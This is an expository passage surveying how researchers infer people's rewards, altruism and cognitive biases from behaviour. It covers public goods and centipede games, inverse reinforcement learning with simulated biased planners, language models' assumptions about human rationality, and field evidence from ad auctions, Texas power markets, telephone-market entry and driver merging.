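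Goeree, Holt and Laury assumed a logit response in which a player's reward is her own money plus w times the money of the others. Their best estimate of w was 0.10, so a typical player would give up 10 cents for others to gain a dollar. Their estimate of noise, the inverse of the precision λ, was 19 cents.

The table shows how much the noise matters in the four versions where groups of four faced the lowest and highest benefits. Without noise, players who give some of their tokens must be indifferent between giving and keeping, so w equals the cost of giving divided by the benefit to others. The last column gives the w at which the logit response, with noise of 19 cents, predicts the average gift.

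| Cost of giving a token | Total benefit to others | Average tokens given | w without noise | w with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 18 cents | 14.3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 10.7 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 3 cents | 18 cents | 10.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 4.9 | 0.50 | −0.06 |

The same people played every version, yet an observer who ignored noise would think they cared eight or nine times as much about others in the last version as in the first. Ignoring noise exaggerates kindness most when giving is expensive and does little good, because a perfect reasoner would have to be very kind to give anything. Allowing for noise makes the estimates much more consistent.

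The total amount people give is a poor measure of kindness. With noise of 19 cents, a selfish player would give 9.6 tokens on average when each costs her 1 cent, whatever the benefit to others. People gave only slightly more (10.7) when that benefit was 6 cents, but they gave 14.3 when it was 18 cents. This increase is better evidence that they cared about others. It also counts against the idea that people enjoy giving regardless of how much good it does, and a model based on that idea fitted the data worse.

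Estimates for individual players varied widely around the average, from about −0.5 to 0.45, although most of the negative ones could be due to chance. The model also overpredicts giving in a version where each token given cost the player 1 cent and earned a single partner 2 cents. It predicts about 10 tokens, but people gave only 6.7.

A more recent result raises doubts about how far the method generalises. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people making a single decision did not give more when the return was higher. The students in the earlier experiment saw all ten versions in one handout and often revised their answers. Comparing the versions may have prompted them to respond to differences they would otherwise have ignored.

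### Passing in the centipede game

Kindness and error are also hard to separate in the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each either ends the game by taking the larger share of a pile of money or passes and lets the pile grow. Suppose the game has at most four moves, and the shares start at 40 and 10 cents and double with each pass. At the last move, the second player earns $3.20 by taking. If he passes, he gets $1.60 and the first player gets $6.40, so he takes if he is selfish. The first player should anticipate this and take at the third move, and the same reasoning leads back to taking at the first move.

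McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that people did not play this way. They explained passing by supposing that players are unsure whether they face an altruist. In the example, the first player earns 40 cents by taking. If she passes, she gets 20 cents if her opponent takes, but can take $1.60 if he passes too. Passing is worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that he will pass. He may even pass to make her think he is an altruist. According to the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science (1994), they assumed in their model that only a small percentage of players were altruists, so most of those who pass could be selfish. EconPort, an economics teaching site, lists mistakes as the other main explanation for passing.

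Limited foresight can produce the same behaviour without any altruists. A level-1 player, who expects her opponent to choose at random, passes at every move except the last. A first player takes immediately only if she reasons four steps, and few people in Nagel's guessing games reasoned even three.

The last move is more informative. A selfish player has no reason to pass there, because the other player has no later move for him to influence or predict. Passing costs him $1.60 and gives the other player an extra $5.60, so unless the pass is a mistake, his w must be at least 0.29. An observer who treated all passes alike would mistake many selfish players for kind ones.

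An experimenter can also stop the pile from growing. When the total is fixed, kindness gives a player no reason to pass unless she cares more about the other player than about herself, and selfish players have no reason to imitate kind ones. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* found that people still frequently departed from the equilibrium. As with Andreoni's rank pay, some of the behaviour that looked like kindness persisted when kindness could no longer explain it, which makes that behaviour weaker evidence of kindness.

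### Watching the same person in different groups

Outside the laboratory, an observer usually can't change the payoffs but may be able to watch the same person with different companions. Suppose a cook always keeps the pot full when she works with a colleague who loves cooking. She may love cooking too, or she may be helping him. If she fills the pot less often with a colleague who cares only about serving meals, she was probably helping.

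Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this idea into a theorem in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They assume that a person's reward is what she wants for herself plus w times the average of what her companions want for themselves. They prove that an observer who sees each person in two sufficiently different groups can recover each person's w exactly and her own rewards up to a constant. For a task done in pairs, three people are enough, because they can form three pairs. The proof assumes that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium and know one another's wants, and that the observer knows the players' precision.

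In practice, an observer has limited data and doesn't know the precision. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore also developed a method that assumes only that behaviour is close to equilibrium. They tested it only on simulated players, including some in randomly generated games with three players and 512 possible situations. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the average squared error in w fell from 0.352 with data from one group to 0.024 with the same amount of data from four different groups. A method that assumed quantal response equilibrium improved less, from 0.059 to 0.040. The simulated players were in such an equilibrium, so this method already had the right behavioural model and had less to gain from more groups.

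They also simulated a kitchen staffed by pairs of mildly spiteful chefs. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in w from 0.076 to 0.008. They then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner for a chef. When the rewards came from a competing method applied to only one pair, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made him worse off, because the method had inferred what he wanted incorrectly.

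In these tests, nobody was confused about the rules, and each person's w stayed the same whoever they worked with. Conditional cooperators don't fit the assumption of a fixed w if they really are responding to others. A cook might care about a generous colleague but not a selfish one, so changing her companions would change both her kindness and the people it could benefit. An observer who assumed a fixed w could then mistake her reaction to a colleague for a change in how much she had to gain by cooking.

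## Computer tests: simulated people with known biases, and language models as observers

Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the true value of each cook's kindness, so they could measure exactly how far off their estimates were. Other researchers use the same approach to study biases. They give a simulated person a known reward and a known bias and record what she does. They then infer her reward under two behavioural models, one that includes the bias and one that leaves it out, and compare both answers with the true reward. The difference in accuracy is the accuracy lost by using the wrong model. Experimenters cannot measure this loss directly in real people, because they cannot give someone a bias.

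### Planting one bias at a time

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) built their simulated people from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation is the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows. They created each bias by changing one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | How the simulated person differs from a perfect planner |
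|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Chooses noisily, by the logit response |
| Chances of each outcome | Misjudges her control over chance events, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Size of each reward | Weighs losses and gains differently, and responds less and less to larger amounts |
| Adding rewards over time | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
| Discounting | Looks only a few steps ahead, or cares too little about the future |

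Chan and colleagues placed these people in three settings. The first was a set of 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. The second was a five-by-five grid of ice with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect, where the person slipped sideways on a fifth of her moves. In the third, a driver merged into a lane between two slower cars. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

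A person's bias often helped an observer who knew about it. In the random worlds, with enough observations, each bias made a person's wants easier to infer than a perfect planner's at some strength of the bias. The one exception was weighing losses and gains differently. A perfect planner often does the same thing whatever she wants. On the ice, for example, she walks around a hole to reach a reward worth 4 whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so the observer can tell from her path whether it is.

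The driving test had four possible rewards, differing in how much the driver cared about speed. An observer who gave each reward equal probability would have a log loss of 1.39. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this only to 1.38, because she merged in much the same way whatever her reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and watching her reduced the loss to 0.69, which corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about 50%.

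When the observer wrongly assumed plain logit noise, his inferences got much worse. In both the random worlds and the driving test, Chan and colleagues found that this drop was far larger than any difference between biases the observer knew about. He could even do worse than if he had ignored the person's behaviour and kept his initial guess.

### A short-sighted walker

One example shows how watching someone can leave an observer worse informed. A person on the ice has a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. She looks only four steps ahead, so she doesn't see the larger reward and walks to the smaller one.

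Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, and that the observer knows only that each is worth a whole number from 0 to 4. This example ignores the length of the walk to keep the arithmetic simple. The observer starts with 25 equally likely combinations. If he knows that she is short-sighted, he learns only that the near reward is worth more than 0. This leaves 20 combinations, so the probability he gives to the true one rises from 4% to 5%.

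If he assumes a logit response with a precision of 10, he thinks she compared the two rewards and almost certainly chose the better one. He then gives the true combination a probability of less than one in 100 trillion. His log loss is 32.5, compared with 3.2 if he had never watched her. Assuming a precision of 1 would make him less confident and reduce the loss to 5.6, which is still worse than not watching.

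The opposite mistake, assuming that a person is short-sighted when she isn't, does much less harm here. Suppose the near reward is worth 4 and the far one 1, and a person who sees both walks to the near one. An observer who correctly assumes a precision of 10 gives the true combination of values a probability of 8%, and one who wrongly thinks she is short-sighted gives it 5%. The short-sighted model is safer in this example because an observer using it draws weaker conclusions from the same walk.

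An observer may not need to know a person's bias precisely. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed plain logit noise. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was also better than ignoring short-sightedness. This agrees with the lunar-lander experiments of Hong and colleagues, where the inferred reward improved steadily as the observer's model of the person improved.

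### Inferring the bias along with the reward

An observer who doesn't know a person's bias can try to infer it along with the person's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that considers many possible combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and attitudes to the future. It calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to update that combination's probability.

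The bias they studied is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. People who discount this way change their minds as a reward gets closer. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

In the main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started. If she wanted a donut all along, she took an inefficient route. She may instead have set out for the café and given in to temptation.

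The second explanation narrows down her tastes. Suppose k is 1, the nearer donut shop is three steps from her starting point, the other is four steps away and the café is seven. If a donut is worth 1 and a meal at the café is worth U, then at the start the meal counts for U/8 and the nearest donut for 1/4, so she sets out for the café only if U is above 2. At the door of the second donut shop, the donut counts for 1 and the café, now three steps away, for U/4, so she gives in only if U is below 4. She therefore values a meal at the café at between two and four donuts, even though she ate a donut.

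Beliefs complicate the inference. Beth avoids the second donut shop by taking a longer route to the café. She may have foreseen that the donuts would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program assigns a probability to each explanation.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. In another, 50 people saw someone choose donuts on two trips and the café on one. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought she did. The 54% figure is too close to an even split to show that people generally infer a preference for the option chosen less often. The first experiment is better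 evidence that observers allow for temptation.

Neither experiment shows that the inferences are correct, because neither had a true preference to compare them with. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to consider. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Given a map and the rewards on it, the network predicts the person's moves. To infer unknown rewards, the observer keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network's predictions match the person's actual moves.

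Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's rewards from her way of planning, so Shah and colleagues gave the observer extra information. In one method, the observer was given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 examples and learned how the person planned before inferring the rest. In the other, it was given no rewards and started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

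The twelve simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner, five biased planners, and a noisy version of each of these six. The biased planners were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, subject to temptation they foresaw, or subject to temptation they did not foresee. Each demonstrator moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares held a reward or penalty. Shah and colleagues then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned. The table averages their results over the six demonstrators in each group.

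| How the observer models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planners | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on logit planners | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, using known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts as a perfect planner and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation in place of a network | 96% | 48% |

Both learning methods did better on average than methods that assumed perfect or logit planning, but most of their advantage came from handling noise. When the demonstrators were biased but not noisy, a network trained on perfect planners did as well as the networks that learned the bias.

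Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, based on the perfect demonstrator, for whom the exact calculation earned 98% and the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. Their full results support that conclusion for demonstrators without noise, but not for most of the noisy ones. With the noisy version of the perfect demonstrator, the exact calculation earned only 9%, probably because it assumed far too little noise. They did not test an exact calculation with the right amount of noise, which might have beaten the networks for demonstrators both with and without noise.

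Their results also show that predictive accuracy can be a poor measure of how good an inferred reward is. When Shah and colleagues removed the starting assumption that people plan well, the version that adjusted everything together correctly predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's moves after the researchers rearranged the walls. But acting on its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the best possible total. The exact calculation predicted 26% of her moves, and acting on its rewards earned 98%. A researcher who chose between these models by accuracy would have picked the one with much worse rewards, though accuracy is a rough measure here because several moves are often equally good.

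A wrong model looks much less harmful in these tests than in those of Chan and colleagues, partly because the tests measure different things. An observer can earn most of the reward in these grids by knowing little more than where the best square is. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which depends on how well the observer identifies the whole reward function. A rough model may be good enough for a machine that takes someone to her favourite place, but researchers studying kindness need to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

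### Several players at once

In all the tests so far, the simulated person acted alone. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for several players in large games whose rules the observer doesn't fully know. It assumes a form of noisy equilibrium in which the players' actions can be correlated. This equilibrium results when players take turns revising their actions, each by a logit response to what the others are currently doing, until the frequency of each combination of actions settles down.

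Suppose both drivers at the crossing are selfish and have a precision of 1. Each stops 27% of the time when the other is stopping and 73% of the time when the other is going. After enough revisions, there is a 73% chance that one driver is stopping and the other is going. In a quantal response equilibrium with the same precision, the chance is only 50%, because each driver responds to the other's average behaviour. Yu and colleagues' assumption therefore suits drivers who can see each other slow down better than drivers who must decide at the same moment.

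To find the rewards, the method sets two programs against each other. One generates play. The other sees an action and judges whether it came from the demonstrators or from the first program. Its estimate of the probability that the action came from a demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q),

where f is a score that it learns for the action and q is the probability that the first program would take the action. The first program learns to play so that the second can't tell the difference. If it succeeds, D is one half and exp(f) equals q. The score is then the logarithm of how often players take the action. Under a logit response with a precision of 1, that is the value of the action, up to a constant that is the same for all actions. A further term separates the immediate reward from the value of the position the action leads to.

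In tasks that mixed cooperation and competition, Yu and colleagues report that the inferred rewards were highly correlated with the true ones. This is encouraging, but the correlation can be high even when the inferred social motives are wrong. Suppose a player values a point for the other player 0.2 times as much as a point for herself, and the two players' payoffs vary equally and independently. If a method correctly inferred her concern for her own payoff but missed her kindness completely, the inferred reward would still have a correlation of 0.98 with her true reward.

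The demonstrators in these tests were also software, trained until it was good at the task. Any randomness left in its choices is close to what the method assumes. People who misunderstand the rules or stop reasoning after two steps would fit that assumption less well.

Errors in the observer's measurements can also make the inferred rewards less accurate, particularly when players compete. Bergerson describes a simulated game in which two players balance a ball on a beam. When researchers added noise to the recorded movements, the inferred rewards stayed accurate if the players cooperated, but got worse if they competed and the signal was less than about 100 times as strong as the noise.

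Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2021), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, gave simulated players known biases. The players reason only a limited number of steps ahead, as in level-k models, and judge risk according to cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and feel losses more strongly than gains.

A distorted view of risk can look like kindness. Suppose that a driver who goes first at a junction gains 1 point and the other driver loses 1, unless they crash, in which case each loses 10. If the chance of a crash is 5%, then by going first she gains 0.45 points on average and he loses 1.45. A selfish driver who treats the 5% chance as 10% expects to lose 0.1 points by going, so she waits. An observer who thinks she judges the risk correctly will infer that she values the other driver's points at least 0.31 times as much as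 her own.

In a simulated game in which two players navigated around each other, Tian and colleagues inferred the players' rewards, depth of reasoning and attitudes to risk together. The inferred rewards were more accurate than those from a method that assumed the players were neutral about risk. So an observer can sometimes separate these motives and biases, at least when the players have the biases the observer's model allows for. But depth of reasoning may not stay fixed. Bergerson notes that a related method, applied to real drivers, gave signs that their depth of reasoning changed as they competed to go first.

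### Where knowledge of real biases might come from

A simulation can show how much error comes from overlooking short-sightedness, but not whether real people are short-sighted. Chan and colleagues point out that people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists have yet to discover. Researchers have to learn about these biases from evidence about real people, such as the laboratory games in which they measured how deeply players reason.

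Large language models learn to produce text from a huge amount of human writing, so they may have also learned how people behave. If so, an observer could simply describe someone's actions to a model and ask what she wanted. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this idea on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3.

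First, the models had to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. A typical problem offers a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. The rational benchmark was to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues showed the language models 47 choices between sets of items and had them judge how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular item. For example, someone who takes one candy and gives up two others shows a stronger liking for it than someone who gives up only one. In another version the items were electric shocks, which changes the inference because a person may choose one shock over two only to avoid the extra pain. They compared the language models' rankings with those of human observers and of rational models, which assume a logit response and use Bayes' rule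 to infer preferences from choices.

The table shows the correlations for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step before answering. In the gambles row, "people" means those who made the choices, while in the other two rows it means human observers who judged someone else's choices.

| Task | GPT-4o and people | GPT-4o and the rational model | People and the rational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting gambles | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
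| Judging choices of candy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Judging choices of shocks | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o predicted that people's choices would follow the higher average payoff much more closely than they did. Some of the difference comes from the format, because the model usually gave the same answer whenever a problem was repeated, whereas people were often divided. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

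In the candy task, GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with human observers, and both interpreted choices as though the person had chosen rationally. This agreement is weak evidence that either was right about what the chooser wanted, because the task had no true preferences to compare their inferences with. Checking a language model's inferences against human judgement can therefore miss a mistake that both make.

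This result seems to conflict with Evans and colleagues' experiments, in which human judges readily explained a walker's route by temptation. But a donut shop beside the route suggests temptation, while a choice between sets of candy gives no hint that anything went wrong. People may assume that others are rational until they see a reason not to. Liu and colleagues did not test whether language models do the same.

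### Newer models, and language models as players

Liu and colleagues ran the inference test in April and May 2024, and newer systems have since replaced all five language models they tested. The more capable language models agreed more closely with both the rational models and human observers, and step-by-step reasoning increased the agreement. If this trend has continued, current systems would interpret people's choices as rational even more than those five did.

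Much of the later work has studied language models as decision-makers, which is only indirect evidence about how they interpret others. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models tasks from psychology and experimental economics. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people, biases included, on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. A single label such as "too rational" may therefore not describe newer models well. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) and *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) also examine language models' own behavior in strategic settings.

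Researchers might also use language models as stand-ins for people when they test inference methods, but the models behave differently from people, so a method that worked well on them could fail on people. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models are more inclined to cooperate than people and differ less from one another. In Zheng and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, the language models that lost to a simple program did better than people against another program, which repeated its winning moves. As with people, the researcher would also not know the models' true rewards.

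When a noisy equilibrium is fitted to a language model's play, the estimated precision depends on the model's temperature setting. The model scores each possible next word and picks one at random according to those scores, and the temperature controls how random the pick is. In the simplest case, where the scores for two actions differ by λ times the difference in reward, the observed precision is λ divided by the temperature. A model that picks an action worth one point more than the alternative 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 would then pick it 88% of the time at a temperature of one half. An observer who didn't know the temperature had changed would think the model had become twice as precise or cared twice as much about the payoff.

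In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct their earlier results, for which they had fitted λ to the play of seven language models in games that included bluffing and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They no longer treat λ as a measure of rationality because, they say, the fitted values mix a model's responsiveness to payoffs with its temperature and depend on the units of the payoffs. Giving each model its own fixed rate of bluffing predicted new choices at least as well as any of the quantal response equilibria they tried.

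The researchers also found errors in their records of the games. A limit on answer length had cut off some models before they chose an action, and the software had filled in a fixed action without warning. An observer inferring motives from those records would have been explaining choices the models never made.

Even valid choices depended on how Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the game. In the bluffing game, each player received a secret number and could claim to have a higher one. Rewording the description raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. An observer who fitted payoffs to GPT-4o-mini's choices would have inferred very different attitudes to bluffing under the two descriptions.

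## Field data: auctions, power markets and roads

Advertisers, power companies and drivers have more at stake than people in a laboratory, and many have made the same kind of decision thousands of times. If small prizes and inexperience caused most of the mistakes in laboratory games, equilibrium models should work better for these people. This prediction is hard to test without knowing their true rewards, so the most useful field studies let researchers check part of the answer, such as what it costs to run a power plant or whether a firm that entered a market survived.

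### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their regret method to search advertising on Microsoft's Bing. Each time someone searches, Bing multiplies every advertiser's bid by a score and ranks the advertisers by the result. An advertiser pays only if the user clicks her ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept her position. The observer sees an advertiser's clicks and payments and wants to know what a click is worth to her.

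Suppose she gets 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher bid, held all week, would have brought 20 more clicks a day and cost $60 more, so if she has no regret, a click is worth at most $3 to her. A lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $40, so a click is worth at least $2. In general, if another bid would have changed her clicks by ΔP and her payments by ΔC, her value v must satisfy

v ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε,

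where ε is the regret the observer allows. If he allows $10 a day, the range widens to between $1.50 and $3.50. He repeats the calculation for every possible bid and keeps the values that satisfy all the inequalities.

Sometimes no value per click is consistent with an advertiser's bids unless the analyst allows for some regret. An advertiser who switches between high and low bids may pay more than she would have paid for the same number of clicks with a steady bid. If she overpays by $10 a day, her regret is at least $10 a day, whatever a click is worth to her.

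Giving up the equilibrium assumption makes the estimates less precise. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that, constants aside, the error in the estimated range is at most (log N)^(1/3) times the error in an equilibrium estimate, where N is the number of auctions. For a million auctions, this limit is about 2.4. Because the error shrinks only with roughly the cube root of N, the observer might need about 17 times as many auctions to match the precision of the equilibrium estimate.

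They studied nine accounts from one industry for a week, choosing accounts whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, because software was probably setting them. Each account had many listings, each with its own bid. For every listing, they found the value that implied the least regret, measured as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid. In about 30% of listings, this regret was close to zero or negative. Regret can be negative because an advertiser who adapts to a changing market may beat every fixed bid. In the other 70%, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%, so the worst listings earned only 60% of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

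Most of these listings were therefore not at equilibrium, even though the advertisers were spending real money and using bidding software. The regret figures may be too low, because the method picks whichever value per click makes the advertiser look best. But the method also assumes that a click's value stays fixed all week, so an advertiser whose value changed could appear to have regret when she was bidding well. The nine accounts changed their bids unusually often, so they provide little evidence about advertisers who set a bid and leave it alone.

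The bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values. The true values were unknown, but the inferred ones may be too high. In Nisan and Noti's laboratory auctions, a similar minimum-regret estimate put the lowest values 37% too high under the same kind of pricing rule. With an error that large, an advertiser who seemed to bid 60% of her value would really be bidding about 82% of it. Advertisers also seemed to bid slightly further below their value on listings with more regret. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that these advertisers were still experimenting with low bids, but the method might also overestimate values more when bids are erratic.

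### Power companies whose costs researchers can see

Power markets offer a better check. Companies in the Texas electricity market submit schedules of how much power they will supply at each price, and researchers can observe their marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) used the schedules and costs to estimate how deeply each company reasons instead of assuming it.

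A simplified example shows why the cost data matter. Let Q be the amount a company sells at price p, c its marginal cost, and s the amount of sales it loses when it raises its price by $1. The higher price earns it Q more dollars on what it still sells, but loses it a profit of p − c on each of s megawatt-hours. At the best price the two are equal, so

p = c + Q/s.

Consider a small company with a cost of $30 per megawatt-hour. Its rivals respond strongly to price, so s is 50, and in equilibrium it should ask $32 for 100 megawatt-hours. But its trader thinks the rivals will hardly respond and that s is only 5, so she asks $50. An observer who assumes equilibrium sees the $50 bid, calculates from the rivals' actual bids that the markup should be $2, and infers a cost of $48, which is 60% too high. An observer who knows that the cost is $30 can instead infer that the trader misjudged her rivals.

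Her mistake also wastes resources. At a market price of $32, she offers 10 megawatt-hours instead of 100, so a more expensive plant may have to supply the other 90.

The small Texas companies made errors in this direction. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier study of the same market, found that several of them submitted schedules that were much too steep, asking too much for additional power. Collusion, transmission limits and the technical costs of adjusting output could not account for this. Larger companies bid close to optimally. Xiao (2016), in a *Discussion* of the later work, described the difference between predicted and actual bids as a "remarkable departure by small firms".

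Hortaçsu and colleagues explained the differences with a cognitive hierarchy model, in which companies reason to different depths about their rivals. They found that a company's size and its managers' education both affected its sophistication. Their slides contrast two companies. One had 13 generating units with about 18,000 megawatts of capacity and a trader with a background in energy trading. The other had two units with about 500 megawatts, and its trader had spent 22 years in system operations and only two on a trading desk. The smaller company also had less to gain from better bidding, so it may have been sensible not to spend more on traders.

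Even when the costs are known, the observer must make assumptions about how a company with a given depth of reasoning forms its beliefs. Pakes (2017), in discussion slides also titled *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, pointed out that the researchers had little earlier work to draw on and so had to make detailed, untested assumptions. The evidence that small companies depart from equilibrium is therefore stronger than the evidence that shallow reasoning explains why.

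### Entering local telephone markets

In most industries, researchers can't observe costs this directly. In *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) studied how firms chose which US local telephone markets to enter after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened them to competition. More experienced and better-educated managers tended to choose markets with fewer competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao built a model in which managers differ in how well they predict what competitors will do. In their working paper, they describe it as an adaptation of the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues.

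A crowded market can mislead an observer much as a high bid can. Suppose the firms that enter a market split $9 million in earnings equally, and entry costs each firm $4 million. A manager who expects one competitor expects to earn $4.5 million, so she enters. Two competitors enter instead, so her share is only $3 million and she loses $1 million. An observer who assumes that she foresaw both competitors must conclude that entry cost her no more than $3 million.

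Goldfarb and Xiao could not look up each firm's true costs, but they could see what happened to the firms later. Their estimates of managers' ability predicted success in data they had not used to make them. In the working paper, firms with lower estimated ability were also more likely to leave the industry early. One would expect this if these firms had misjudged the competition, but not if they had entered crowded markets because their costs were unusually low. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a manager who predicts competitors well may also be better at hiring staff or keeping customers.

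Estimated ability was also substantially higher by 2004 than in 1998, when the data begin. The firms still in the market behaved more as equilibrium predicts, perhaps because managers had learned or because weaker firms had left. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets* reports that small power companies in Texas also moved closer to the equilibrium benchmark over time. Experience seems to help in the field, as it does in the laboratory, but firms can take years to acquire it.

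### How deeply drivers reason

Studies of drivers have no cost records or later bankruptcies to check against, so most test whether a model can predict driving it was not fitted to. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) studied recordings of drivers forced to merge into an occupied lane. They treated each driver's reward as a weighted sum of safety, progress and comfort, and jointly inferred the weights and the number of steps each driver reasons ahead.

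They used a quantal level-k model in which level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary objects instead of choosing at random. The method first guesses the weights and calculates how a driver at each level would behave. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each level through the recording. Finally, it adjusts the weights to make the recorded driving more likely and repeats the process.

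Suppose a driver in the main lane keeps her speed while another car tries to merge, and that under the current weights, a level-1 driver would do this 20% of the time and a level-2 driver, who expects the other car to wait, would do it 80% of the time. If the two levels start out equally likely, the probability that she is level-2 rises to 80% after one step of the recording and 94% after two.

She might also keep her speed because she cares little about safety. The method can separate the two explanations partly because it assigns one set of weights to all main-lane drivers and another to all merging drivers, and lets only depth of reasoning vary between recordings. If some drivers are more careful than others, the method will tend to attribute that difference wrongly to depth of reasoning.

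Tian and colleagues fitted the model to 30 interactions and tested it on 15 others. They compared it with a model in which everyone reasons one step, and with a leader-follower model in which each driver knows the other car's path and responds to it.

| Model | Decisions to yield or not that it reproduced | Average distance from the real paths |
|---|---|---|
| Depth inferred for each driver | 93% | 10.9 |
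| Everyone reasons one step | 73% | 17.4 |
| Leader and follower | 60% | 24.0 |

These percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 of the 15 interactions. A difference of three interactions could easily be due to chance, although the distances show the same pattern. The test included no equilibrium model, so it doesn't show whether inferring depth is better than assuming equilibrium.

The inferred motives differed more clearly between models than the predictions did. When the method inferred depth of reasoning, the main-lane driver seemed to care mostly about progress and comfort, while the merging driver seemed to balance progress, comfort and safety. When it assumed that everyone reasons one step, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. Under the leader-follower model, the main-lane driver's weights depended on the random starting point, so she seemed to care mostly about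 safety in some runs and progress in others.

Tian and colleagues prefer the first result because it fits the intuition that drivers with right of way leave safety to others. This intuition is plausible, but it is not an independent record of what drivers want. Tian and colleagues also tested the method on simulated drivers, and the weights it inferred correlated closely with the true ones. But the simulated drivers reasoned exactly as the method assumes, and the researchers describe the comparison with other methods in this test as mainly a sanity check.

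### One wait, several motives

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, used much more data and did not assume a depth of reasoning in advance. They had drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a crosswalk. For each encounter, they looked for a way to combine safety and progress that made the driver's action the best one under a given model of her reasoning.

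Their example is a driver turning right in front of an oncoming car. The table gives her safety and progress scores.

| | Oncoming car speeds up | Oncoming car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | Safety 0.5, progress 0.1 | Safety 0.8, progress 0.1 |
| She turns | Safety −0.9, progress 1 | Safety 0.2, progress −0.5 |

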